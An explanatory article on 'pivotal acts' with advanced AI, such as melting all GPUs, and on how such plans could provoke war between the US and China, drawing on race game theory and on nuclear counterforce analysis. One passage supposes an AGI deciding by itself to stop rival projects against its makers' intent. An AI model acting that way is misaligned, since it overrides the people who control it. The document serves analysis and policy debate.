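# Pivotal acts with advanced AI and the risk of war between great powers

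## What a pivotal act is

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is an action, usually taken with the help of very capable AI, that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The usual example is stopping every other dangerous AI project in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote up the term in 2015, and it spread after MIRI released a series of his conversations with other researchers in late 2021. Some of the projects that such an act would stop are in countries with nuclear weapons. A government might therefore regard someone else's pivotal act as an attack, and might respond before one happens, out of fear that it will.

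Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the problem of getting such systems to reliably do what their makers intend.

### The definition, and why Yudkowsky guarded it

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. He explains the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous, and the dealer keeps turning cards until an ace comes up. Dealing one percent more slowly changes nothing that matters. If a red ace had an even chance of coming up first, adding one percentage point to that chance would be well worth doing, but Yudkowsky would not call it pivotal. Raising the share of red aces from 10%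 to 90% would count.

Yudkowsky called this a guarded term, meaning one that people should be careful not to stretch, because he expected them to have a motive to do so. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write about truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each link may be true, but by that standard almost any paper bears on human survival, and the money goes to the papers that people already know how to finish. Friendliness between nations was one of Yudkowsky's examples of a diffuse good that too many things contribute to. An act that disables another country's computers, however, seems to affect that friendliness much more directly.

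Researchers originally used "pivotal" for any event that settled the outcome, good or bad, and called an event that settled it badly a "pivotal catastrophe". This left them without a precise word for the good events alone, so by late 2021 they had narrowed "pivotal" to those and used "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones. As a result, calling a plan a pivotal act now implies that it would turn out well, and a government targeted by the plan may disagree.

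Some people also use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years, but under the strict definition a delay counts only if it comes with a way to turn the extra years into a lasting solution. A pivotal act doesn't have to involve force. Founding a global institution that could effectively regulate AI would qualify. So would publishing an article so clear that nobody who read it could build a misaligned AGI by accident, provided that everyone able to build one read it. But most of the candidates people discuss would leave someone able to stop everyone else.

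### Melting the GPUs, and a milder case

The usual example comes from a written conversation in September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment. Yudkowsky's example was to build self-replicating microscopic machines that work in the open air, and to use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He was not proposing to do it. Machines loose in the open world would need a great deal of alignment work, and he said he had an easier act in mind, which he did not name. He said both acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will consider in politics. The GPU example conveys how powerful and outrageous the real act would have to be, while letting him tell anyone who objects, "I don't actually plan on doing that."

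The machines would have to keep melting GPUs for as long as the danger lasted, because the owners would make more chips and try to stop the machines. Unless governments agreed to this, the system would have to resist them. The act would therefore require a lasting power to enforce a ban, and a state would have to decide whether it could live under that power.

A milder example involves no destruction. An AI can design molecular machinery but has no detailed model of human minds. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each has 2,500 years to work on alignment in three months. Yudkowsky counts this as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail, because without it the same people would be working on the problem in a race against everyone else. A rival government might find it almost as alarming as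 the nanomachines, since fifty experts with that much time could also design weapons.

Ngo suggested having the AI itself make progress on alignment faster than humans can, which sounds gentler still. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than having the AI do engineering, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. He thought it made more sense to perform some other pivotal act first.

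### The argument for needing one

The argument assumes that AGI exists and that its builders can scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have it for the first three months to two years. Those few could choose not to scale it to the point where it kills everyone. But others would catch up, and sooner or later someone who is careless, or who doesn't believe in the danger, would have it too. If one such project is enough to end the world, somebody in the first group has to stop the rest before they catch up. Yudkowsky added that the act must require AGI. If humans could do it unaided, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act.

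In this argument, caution at one laboratory does little to reduce the overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. Making one project perfectly safe raises that to only 38%. If the safe project also stops the other nineteen, the chance rises to 100%, minus any risk created by stopping them. That risk includes war with a nuclear-armed state, and the argument as usually made does not estimate it.

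The weakest premise is that one careless project is enough to cause a catastrophe. If careful developers with stronger systems could contain a weaker, careless one, nobody would have to shut it down in advance. Other critics object to the framing. They point out that engineers make nuclear power stations safe with many layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention, and that commercial incentives may push developers towards alignment without any single decisive event. Defenders answer that AGI has no precedent, and that many vaguely helpful measures may never add up to enough to end the danger. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects that merely intending such an act does harm. These disputes are unsettled, but even an unsound argument can matter to governments if the people who run a leading project believe it, or if their rivals think they do.

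Discussions of pivotal acts tend to conflate three questions: whether anyone could carry one out, whether it would be right for one laboratory or government to overrule everyone else, and how states would react. A technically impossible act could still start a war if a rival government thought it possible and imminent. Even an act that most people alive would consider justified could provoke a nuclear response. The risk of war therefore depends on how states would react, which can be studied through historical cases, unlike the feasibility of nanomachines.

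### The same idea in state strategy

Governments do not usually speak of pivotal acts. The nearest idea in strategy is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the phrase familiar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A safety-minded laboratory wants to stop other projects because they endanger everyone, while a government bidding for dominance wants to stop them because they belong to its rivals. But both would have to find foreign data centres, disable them, keep them disabled and survive the response. A government would also not want to melt its own chips, so its version of the act would spare its own side and look even more like conquest.

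Some policy advice already includes something close to this. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Some strategists have gone further and proposed that states openly threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance, a scheme they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

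CNAS also gives reasons to doubt that AGI would make a state dominant. The state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases it might be unable to turn capability into power. The study describes several ways in which AGI might shift the balance, including faster economic growth, influence over information and new military capabilities. Only the military route looks quick enough to shut down a rival's programme within months. It is also not clear that the United States and China are competing for the same thing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's.

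### Deterrence and early attack

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected harm larger than the expected gain. Suppose an attack would bring a gain G, and the victim would retaliate with probability p, doing damage D. A calculating attacker holds back when p × D is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make D so large that p can be small. If the damage would be a hundred times as large as the gain, any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough. The opponent must believe both that the threat is real and that it will be left in peace if it holds back. A bid for dominance destroys the second belief, and a state that expects to lose its independence anyway gains little from restraint.

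Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. States secure it by hiding some weapons on submarines or mobile launchers and burying others in hardened silos. Even a strike that destroys 95% of 300 warheads leaves fifteen, and one that destroys 99% leaves three. When two powers can each destroy the other even after being struck first, the situation is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Melting a country's GPUs would not in itself damage its warheads, so a nuclear power targeted by a pivotal act could still retaliate unless the same AI could also disarm it.

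A pre-emptive attack strikes a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack, while a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. The textbook case of pre-emption is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. The textbook case of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon. Many international lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a distant one. Bombing an AI project because it might bring dominance in two years would be preventive, and so would most pivotal acts from the target's point of view. The distinction gets harder to apply if a rival could go from a breakthrough to using it within weeks, because by the time an attack looked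 imminent it might be too late to stop.

### Who leads in December 2026

The United States leads China by roughly three to eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 into early 2026 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. American models have held the record since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it in November with a score of 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

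The lower figure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese, but the figure is only a proxy because Chinese companies also build closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. The gap is wider in cyber operations, the skill most useful for sabotage. Barry puts the best Chinese open model 6-7 months behind there, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In the spring, the Stanford AI Index called the overall gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by just 2.7%, as Business Today (2026) reported. This conflicts with the other estimates less than it seems to, because a few points on a test can take months to make up.

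The American lead in hardware is much larger. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Three American companies dominate the frontier, but China has dozens of capable developers and, as Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, "no single point of failure". An American project to stop its rivals would have to stop all of them, with a head start of less than a year.

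## How rivals learn of a plan, and why suspicion speeds the race

A plan for a pivotal act could do damage years before anyone can carry it out. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, imagines an institution that intends to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. Force here means violating other people's property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to, so it includes hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, and machine-written media campaigns. Such an institution has to hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. They will struggle to work in good faith with outsiders, and they will start to distrust each other as the staff grows. If they get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor can stop them or prepare a defence.

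Outsiders learn of a plan when staff change jobs and talk. Competitors then know that somebody is willing to break into their machines, and some may fear for their own safety, since a robot attack on hardware could go wrong. They conclude that the winner will take everything, and they hurry. Jokes about such plans have a similar effect, because listeners can't easily tell them from serious proposals. Critch had often heard people say that some laboratory should melt the chip factories, and then say they didn't mean it, but he had also met at least a dozen who did. To Critch's relief, none of the successful laboratories seemed to hold this philosophy in 2022.

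### The replies to Critch

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the downsides of planning to act alone without comparing them with the alternative. Wentworth thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react. He pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Governments still haven't banned it, even though people understand plagues and no giant industry profits from the work. About a year later Wentworth conceded a little, because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities. Yudkowsky more bluntly told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first.

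One commenter doubted that pivotal-act plans add much to racing, because the "incentives to race seem over-determined already". This is fairly persuasive for companies, since money and prestige would drive them to race anyway. It is less persuasive about fear of attack, because a company that plans to destroy its rivals' hardware gives them a reason to expect sabotage that a company racing for profit does not.

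Another commenter suggested a norm under which good people who happen to gain the ability to perform a pivotal act should perform it. Good teams would then have no need to race each other, because each would be content for another to win. This might work among people who already trust one another, but the Chinese government is unlikely to trust a California laboratory's claim to have good intentions. Another comment raises a problem for laboratories with no such plan. An AGI built to avoid terrible side effects might decide to prevent other projects from ending the world, whatever its makers had intended. If rivals think that possible, a sincere denial from the makers won't reassure them.

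The discussion under Raemon (2022), *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, is mostly about whether safety comes from single events or many small changes. It barely touches on racing, but it does show why defenders of pivotal acts will tolerate a good deal of hostility. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, expected AGI to destroy the world by default and saw no smooth way to avoid that. Someone who believes this should accept almost any amount of ill will to improve the chance of survival, but a foreign government that doesn't share the belief will notice only the ill will.

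A post on the Effective Altruism Forum called *Claim* uses a small game to make Critch's point more precise. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to accelerate. Each separate attempt at AGI has a chance p of catastrophe, which is worth −1 to both, while doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 20%, that being first with a friendly AI is worth 1, that coming second is worth 0.6, and that your rival has already accelerated. If the first success lets the winner stop everyone else, there will be only one attempt whether you join or not. Joining gives you an even chance of winning, so a success is worth 0.8 to you on average. Joining is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44, and staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28, so you join.

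Now suppose the winner can't stop anyone. If you join, there will be two attempts, and both must go well. The chance of that is 64%, so joining is worth 0.64 × 0.8 − 0.36, or about 0.15. That is less than the 0.28 from staying out, so you stay out. A credible plan for a pivotal act therefore removes one reason for a laggard to hold back, which is that its own attempt would add to the danger. There could still be tension without such plans, because with these numbers each side would still prefer to be the only one racing, and they would have to settle who gives way.

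### A private laboratory in a rival country

Governments have better ways of learning about a laboratory's plan than its competitors do. Hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google the following year. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, cites both cases in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), along with a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. American agencies probably find Chinese laboratories harder to penetrate, so Beijing is more likely to learn of an American laboratory's plan than Washington is to learn of a Chinese one.

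A government that discovered a rival country's plan would not be much reassured to learn that the laboratory was privately owned. If the laboratory's own government knows and approves, the plan is a state's bid for dominance carried out by a contractor. If that government doesn't know, or can't stop the plan, threatening it may not restrain the people who would act. The laboratory's government might also seize the system once it worked. Chinese law requires firms to assist the state when asked, and officials used to that arrangement may assume that American firms must do the same. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the same volume, warns that companies acting out of step with national policy could set off an escalation that no government chose.

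A hostile response seems likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, expect rivals to meet any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps, one of which is that China would act to avoid being disempowered. These are predictions about Chinese behaviour, not statements by Chinese officials, but they match what one would expect of any state that believed a foreign company was about to gain the power to switch off its computers.

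### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Two governments can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner gets A and the loser gets B, which is smaller but still positive because the loser can adopt the technology later. If both pick the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse, loss of control and war.

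Suppose your rival keeps to the baseline. Accelerating raises your chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and so gains you (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it costs you c. If your rival accelerates, you pay c whatever you do, so accelerating is always better. Both countries therefore accelerate, regardless of what they expect from each other, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table gives your expected payoff for two values of c.

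| Your choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, c = 15 | 60 | 21 |
| Accelerate, c = 15 | 69 | 45 |
| Baseline, c = 30 | 60 | 6 |
| Accelerate, c = 30 | 54 | 30 |

With c at 15, accelerating is better in both columns, so both countries accelerate and get 45 each instead of the 60 they would get by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 30, each country does best to hold back as long as the other does, so mutual restraint becomes stable. But mutual racing is stable too, because a country that holds back alone gets only 6.

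In the second case, the outcome depends on suspicion. Let q be the probability a government assigns to its rival secretly accelerating. Accelerating is the better choice when 24 is greater than (1 − q) × 30, which means when q is above 20%. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint to a race will therefore race if each thinks there is a one in four chance that the other is cheating. If c rises from 30 to 60, restraint remains the better choice until q exceeds 60%.

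A pivotal act also changes B, the runner-up's payoff. The study assumes that the runner-up still benefits from AGI, but a runner-up that expects to lose its computers or its independence may expect to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI. If B falls from 20 to −20 and c stays at 30, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 120 = 36, which exceeds the cost, and both countries face the prisoner's dilemma again even if they trust each other completely. Critch's worry about desperate competitors therefore also applies to states, as long as the rival believes the plan is real.

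Other changes make racing less attractive. If the slower country can copy what the faster one does, x moves towards one half and speed gains little. At x = 0.4, the gain in the first example falls from 24 to 8, below the cost of 15. The result can also reverse if going second has an advantage, or if haste causes small accidents that turn the public against AI. Abraham and colleagues list these possibilities, and acknowledge that real governments have private information and may see the risks differently. Their model also assumes that countries completely control their companies, so it excludes laboratories with their own plans.

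In a second version the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives, and the rounds before it bring ordinary profits from AI. Let p now be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the interim profit when both hold back, and F the profit from accelerating alone. If each country commits to one pace throughout, mutual restraint holds when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

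In the first example, the middle bracket is 24 − 15 = 9. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint lasts if it earns more than 1 extra per round. At 50% it must earn more than 9, and at 90% more than 81. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when it would matter most. The countries can do better by agreeing to respond to any cheating by racing permanently, but then each must be able to detect cheating.

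Neither version lets a country attack its rival's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds that option. In its one-shot game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant result is mutual sabotage. Root finds that "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough, the possibility of striking first, and repeated play all make matters worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support cooperation if AGI is far enough off and the interim rewards are right. In both models, a large enough shared danger can make restraint worthwhile, but it will not sway a government that thinks its rival is exaggerating the danger for tactical reasons.

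### What an outside observer can see

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how hard it is to detect cheating. Intelligence agencies can count chips and photograph data centres, but these measure progress imperfectly. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph them. China's DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 when it released R1, a reasoning model built with much less money and hardware than American companies were using. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

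Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency understands them. It is spread across many companies and sites, at least a dozen of them in the United States by Arnold's count. Spying on all of them is provocative because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it too. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to plant false information about how far behind it is.

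American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence. Or they might miss a new model architecture altogether. Arnold thinks a government would consider the second error so much worse that it would be tempted to act on weak evidence.

A single unreliable report could be enough to end a government's restraint. Suppose the government thinks there is a 3% chance that its rival has secretly accelerated. Its analysts catch 90% of real cases but also raise the alarm over 10% of innocent ones. When they raise an alarm, the chance that it is real is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.097), or about 22%. Most alarms would be false, but 22% is still above the 20% at which racing became the better choice in the RAND game with c at 30.

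In 2026 it became harder for outsiders to judge what a rival's AI can do. The leading laboratories have unreleased models, and outsiders sometimes learn what these can do only from the results. In October an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that overturned a central hypothesis in computer science, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Comparisons of public models, including those that put China three to eight months behind, leave out such systems. The true gap could therefore be wider or narrower, and each government will be tempted to assume whichever worries it more.

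AI is also taking over more of the research. Newman, Khan and colleagues reported in *When AI Builds AI*, based on a July 2025 workshop, that AI was already becoming integral to research at the top companies and that experts disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would follow. By late 2026 AI was writing most of those companies' code. On 22 November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The usual scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. A foreign analyst who relied on published figures would have learned of the change most of a year after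 it began, and only because OpenAI chose to publish.

Public tests gave some warning. The length of the tasks that models can complete had been doubling every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. That is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. But one of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and an analyst relying on it would have missed the change. Insiders get it wrong too. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and a month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the ones on software engineering were much too conservative.

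### Slow and murky, or fast and open

Kreps disagrees that a slower race would be safer. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments know that something transformative is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to it or where their rivals' red lines are. Each government assumes the worst and builds up in response, which frightens the others further. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period before AGI would leave less time for such mistakes. Once developed, AGI might itself help by forecasting how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a round of sanctions.

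Kreps's argument depends on a moderate amount of openness. Governments need published test results, rough figures for computing power and other signs of a rival's progress, but they don't need to see its code. She concedes that this creates a prisoner's dilemma of its own, because a country that discloses while the other conceals may lose out. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which looks much too long as of December 2026. A shorter timeline weakens the case for hurrying, because less of the long ambiguous period is left to cut short.

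Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. Companies and countries that fear losing will cut corners, and the three leading laboratories had already written into their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. The Cold War became fairly stable only after the two sides had spent a long time working out the theory of deterrence, opening channels between their militaries and agreeing on ways to build confidence. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. Brundage expected AI to be superhuman in almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, which was too early, but his general picture has held up better than a prediction of a 15-year wait.

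Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about the race's duration and partly about its intensity. Suppose each year of an ambiguous race carries a 1% chance of war. The total risk is then 18% over twenty years but only 2% over two, which is Kreps's point. But if fitting the same change into two years raises the annual risk to 10%, the total is 19%, about the same as in the slower race. Nobody knows the real numbers, but speed doesn't necessarily bring openness, and competition gives each side reasons to hide what it has. OpenAI's disclosure in November was a step toward the openness Kreps wanted, but keeping models unreleased is not. CNAS thinks the prospects for talks between Washington and Beijing have improved since their leaders discussed AI in May 2026. Ferguson (2026), writing in June, saw little sign of an arms control agreement and described both the corporate race and the superpower race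 as barely controlled. On that evidence, the world is getting the speed Kreps wanted without much of the openness, and Brundage describes it better.

### Days, months or years of warning

Estimates of how long a rival would have to respond vary widely. In Bostrom's "fast takeoff", AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that the first systems able to automate AI development fully could produce dramatically better ones within months. Fixed computing power would slow them down by limiting the number of experiments, as would training runs that each take months, but Forethought thinks plausible workarounds exist. Its scenario needs no new chips, so a government watching for new data centres would see nothing unusual while it happened.

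The useful warning time is shorter than any of these figures because detection takes time. Suppose a project needs six months to get from its breakthrough to a system that could stop its rivals, and a foreign agency needs four months to notice, which leaves its government two months to respond. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a survey of forecasters, set the threshold for rapid acceleration at more than three times the recent pace of progress. At three times the speed, the same project would take two months, and an agency that still needed four months would notice two months after the system was finished.

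With years of warning, a government can catch up, negotiate or harden its defences. It can also check an alarming report against other sources and learn, for example, that a rival's chips were for a cloud service. But it also has time to plan an attack, and it may see a reason to carry it out if it expects to keep falling behind. Theorists of war call this the commitment problem. With months of warning, a government can still send an envoy, ask for an explanation or issue a threat, but it probably can't build a rival system if it is far behind. China is roughly in this position today if it trails by three to eight months.

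With only days or weeks of warning, a government could do almost nothing that it had not prepared beforehand. It couldn't verify a report of a breakthrough, and it might not know which of several companies had made it. Some governments would do nothing, because the facts were never clear enough to justify an attack. Others, foreseeing this, would decide in advance what evidence should trigger sabotage and might partly automate the response. A false alarm could then start a conflict before anyone had time to discover the error.

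## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

Melting a nuclear power's GPUs would leave its missiles intact, so an act meant to leave it helpless must also disarm it. The attacker could do this by destroying the weapons, cutting them off from the people who order their launch, or shooting down whatever is launched.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the word "superweapons" for AI-enabled breakthroughs that could upset the balance of power. Some would give their owner "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Others would cancel nuclear deterrence and give their owner a "strategic monopoly". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something like a monopoly. He predicts that the military advantage from AI would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main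 doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it very unlikely that AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. He compares debates on the question to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because anyone can meet an objection by imagining another capability. So he looks for things that no intelligence could do, such as breaking the laws of physics or predicting which way an enemy general will attack if the general decides by flipping a coin in private.

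### Destroying the arsenal

The locations of missile silos are known, so the hard part of disarming a rival is finding the weapons that move. Missile submarines stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide. China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels and move at night. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent" and locate every mobile launcher.

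Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, went through the case that AI could help disarm a nuclear-armed rival in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and machine learning is well suited to picking out a known vehicle from many images. There is also a precedent at sea, where the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, though it could never find all of them at once. Those submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

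Recent technical work gives reasons to doubt that AI could expose missile submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, looked at quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Of these, only AI that processes passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) improved detection, and the improvement was incremental. Sanchez considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that a state can use the same sensors and underwater drones to protect its own submarines. China is still trying to make submarines easier to find. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese programme called Transparent Ocean, a network of sensors from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. The network is a serious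 problem for American submarines working near China, but missile submarines can hide in most of the Atlantic and Pacific.

If AI speeds up research, the progress expected over the "coming decades" could arrive much sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade. At that rate, thirty years of work on detecting submarines would take three. Submarines can't be replaced that fast. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia class. Work on the first boat began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. AI could find a weakness in the design long before anyone could build a replacement.

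However, the cheapest countermeasures need no advanced technology, so even a state well behind in AI can use them. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or play recordings of a submarine underwater. Suppose it has 100 mobile launchers and builds four convincing dummies for each. An attacker that can hit only 300 of the 500 vehicles destroys 60 real launchers on average and misses 40.

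Fearon's best objection is that nobody can rehearse the attack. Engineers make an air traffic system reliable by running it every day and fixing what fails, but a disarming strike happens only once, and thousands of steps all have to work while an opponent tries to make them fail. An AI could simulate the strike repeatedly, but every simulation would contain the same assumptions about what the enemy had hidden. A president would therefore have to risk the country's cities based on an estimate that nobody could check.

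### Three hundred targets

Suppose the attacker has to destroy 300 targets and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%, and on average three survive. At 99.9% per target, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 74%. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need about 99.997% per target, or one failure in 30,000 attempts.

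These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which may not be true of real attempts. If all 300 weapons contained the same faulty component, the attacker might have a 99% chance of exploiting it. The average number of surviving weapons would still be three, but the attacker would have a 99% chance of disabling all 300 and a 1% chance of disabling none.

The shared flaw could also be on the attacker's side. Suppose each known target has a 99.9% chance of being destroyed, but there is a 5% chance that the attacker's map omits 50 of the 300 targets. The chance of destroying all 300 drops only slightly, while the average number of survivors rises about ninefold.

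| Assumption | Chance that none survive | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% each, independent | 5% | 3 |
| 99.9% each, independent | 74% | 0.3 |
| 99%, all succeed or fail together | 99% | 3 |
| 99.9% each, with a 5% chance of missing 50 | 70% | 2.8 |

An attacker can estimate the reliability of its own missiles by firing some of them on a test range. It can't estimate the 5% that way, because test firings don't reveal launchers it doesn't know about. The defender has good reason to keep several kinds of weapon with different software, so that no single flaw affects them all.

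*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize would have to be. Let π be the chance of complete success, D the damage from retaliation if the strike is incomplete, and I the cost of the attack itself. A calculating attacker strikes only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is small enough to ignore, an attack with a 5% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 19 times the damage from retaliation. At 74%, the prize needs to be worth only about a third of the damage. A small increase in the chance of success against each target can therefore make an attack much more tempting.

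The formula treats every incomplete strike as equally bad, and strategists disagree about whether it should. Winter-Levy says that most academics consider a 90% success rate meaningless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Damage limitation makes some sense against single-warhead missiles but less against submarines, because each submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads and a single survivor might destroy all twenty cities.

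### Geist's argument and the October refutation

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim than Fearon in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He argues that finding all of an enemy's weapons is computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no feasible computer could finish it. The obstacle is sensor fusion, which requires working out which readings from different sensors come from the same object. Computers can match the readings of two sensors quickly, but matching three or more is NP-hard in its general form, so no known method solves every case quickly.

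Fearon summarizes the argument without naming the assumption behind it, and since October 2026 it has mattered which assumption is used. The usual one is that P does not equal NP, which means that no method can solve an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. The stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation of that hypothesis on 26 October (Moon 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*), and Anthropic published its own refutation.

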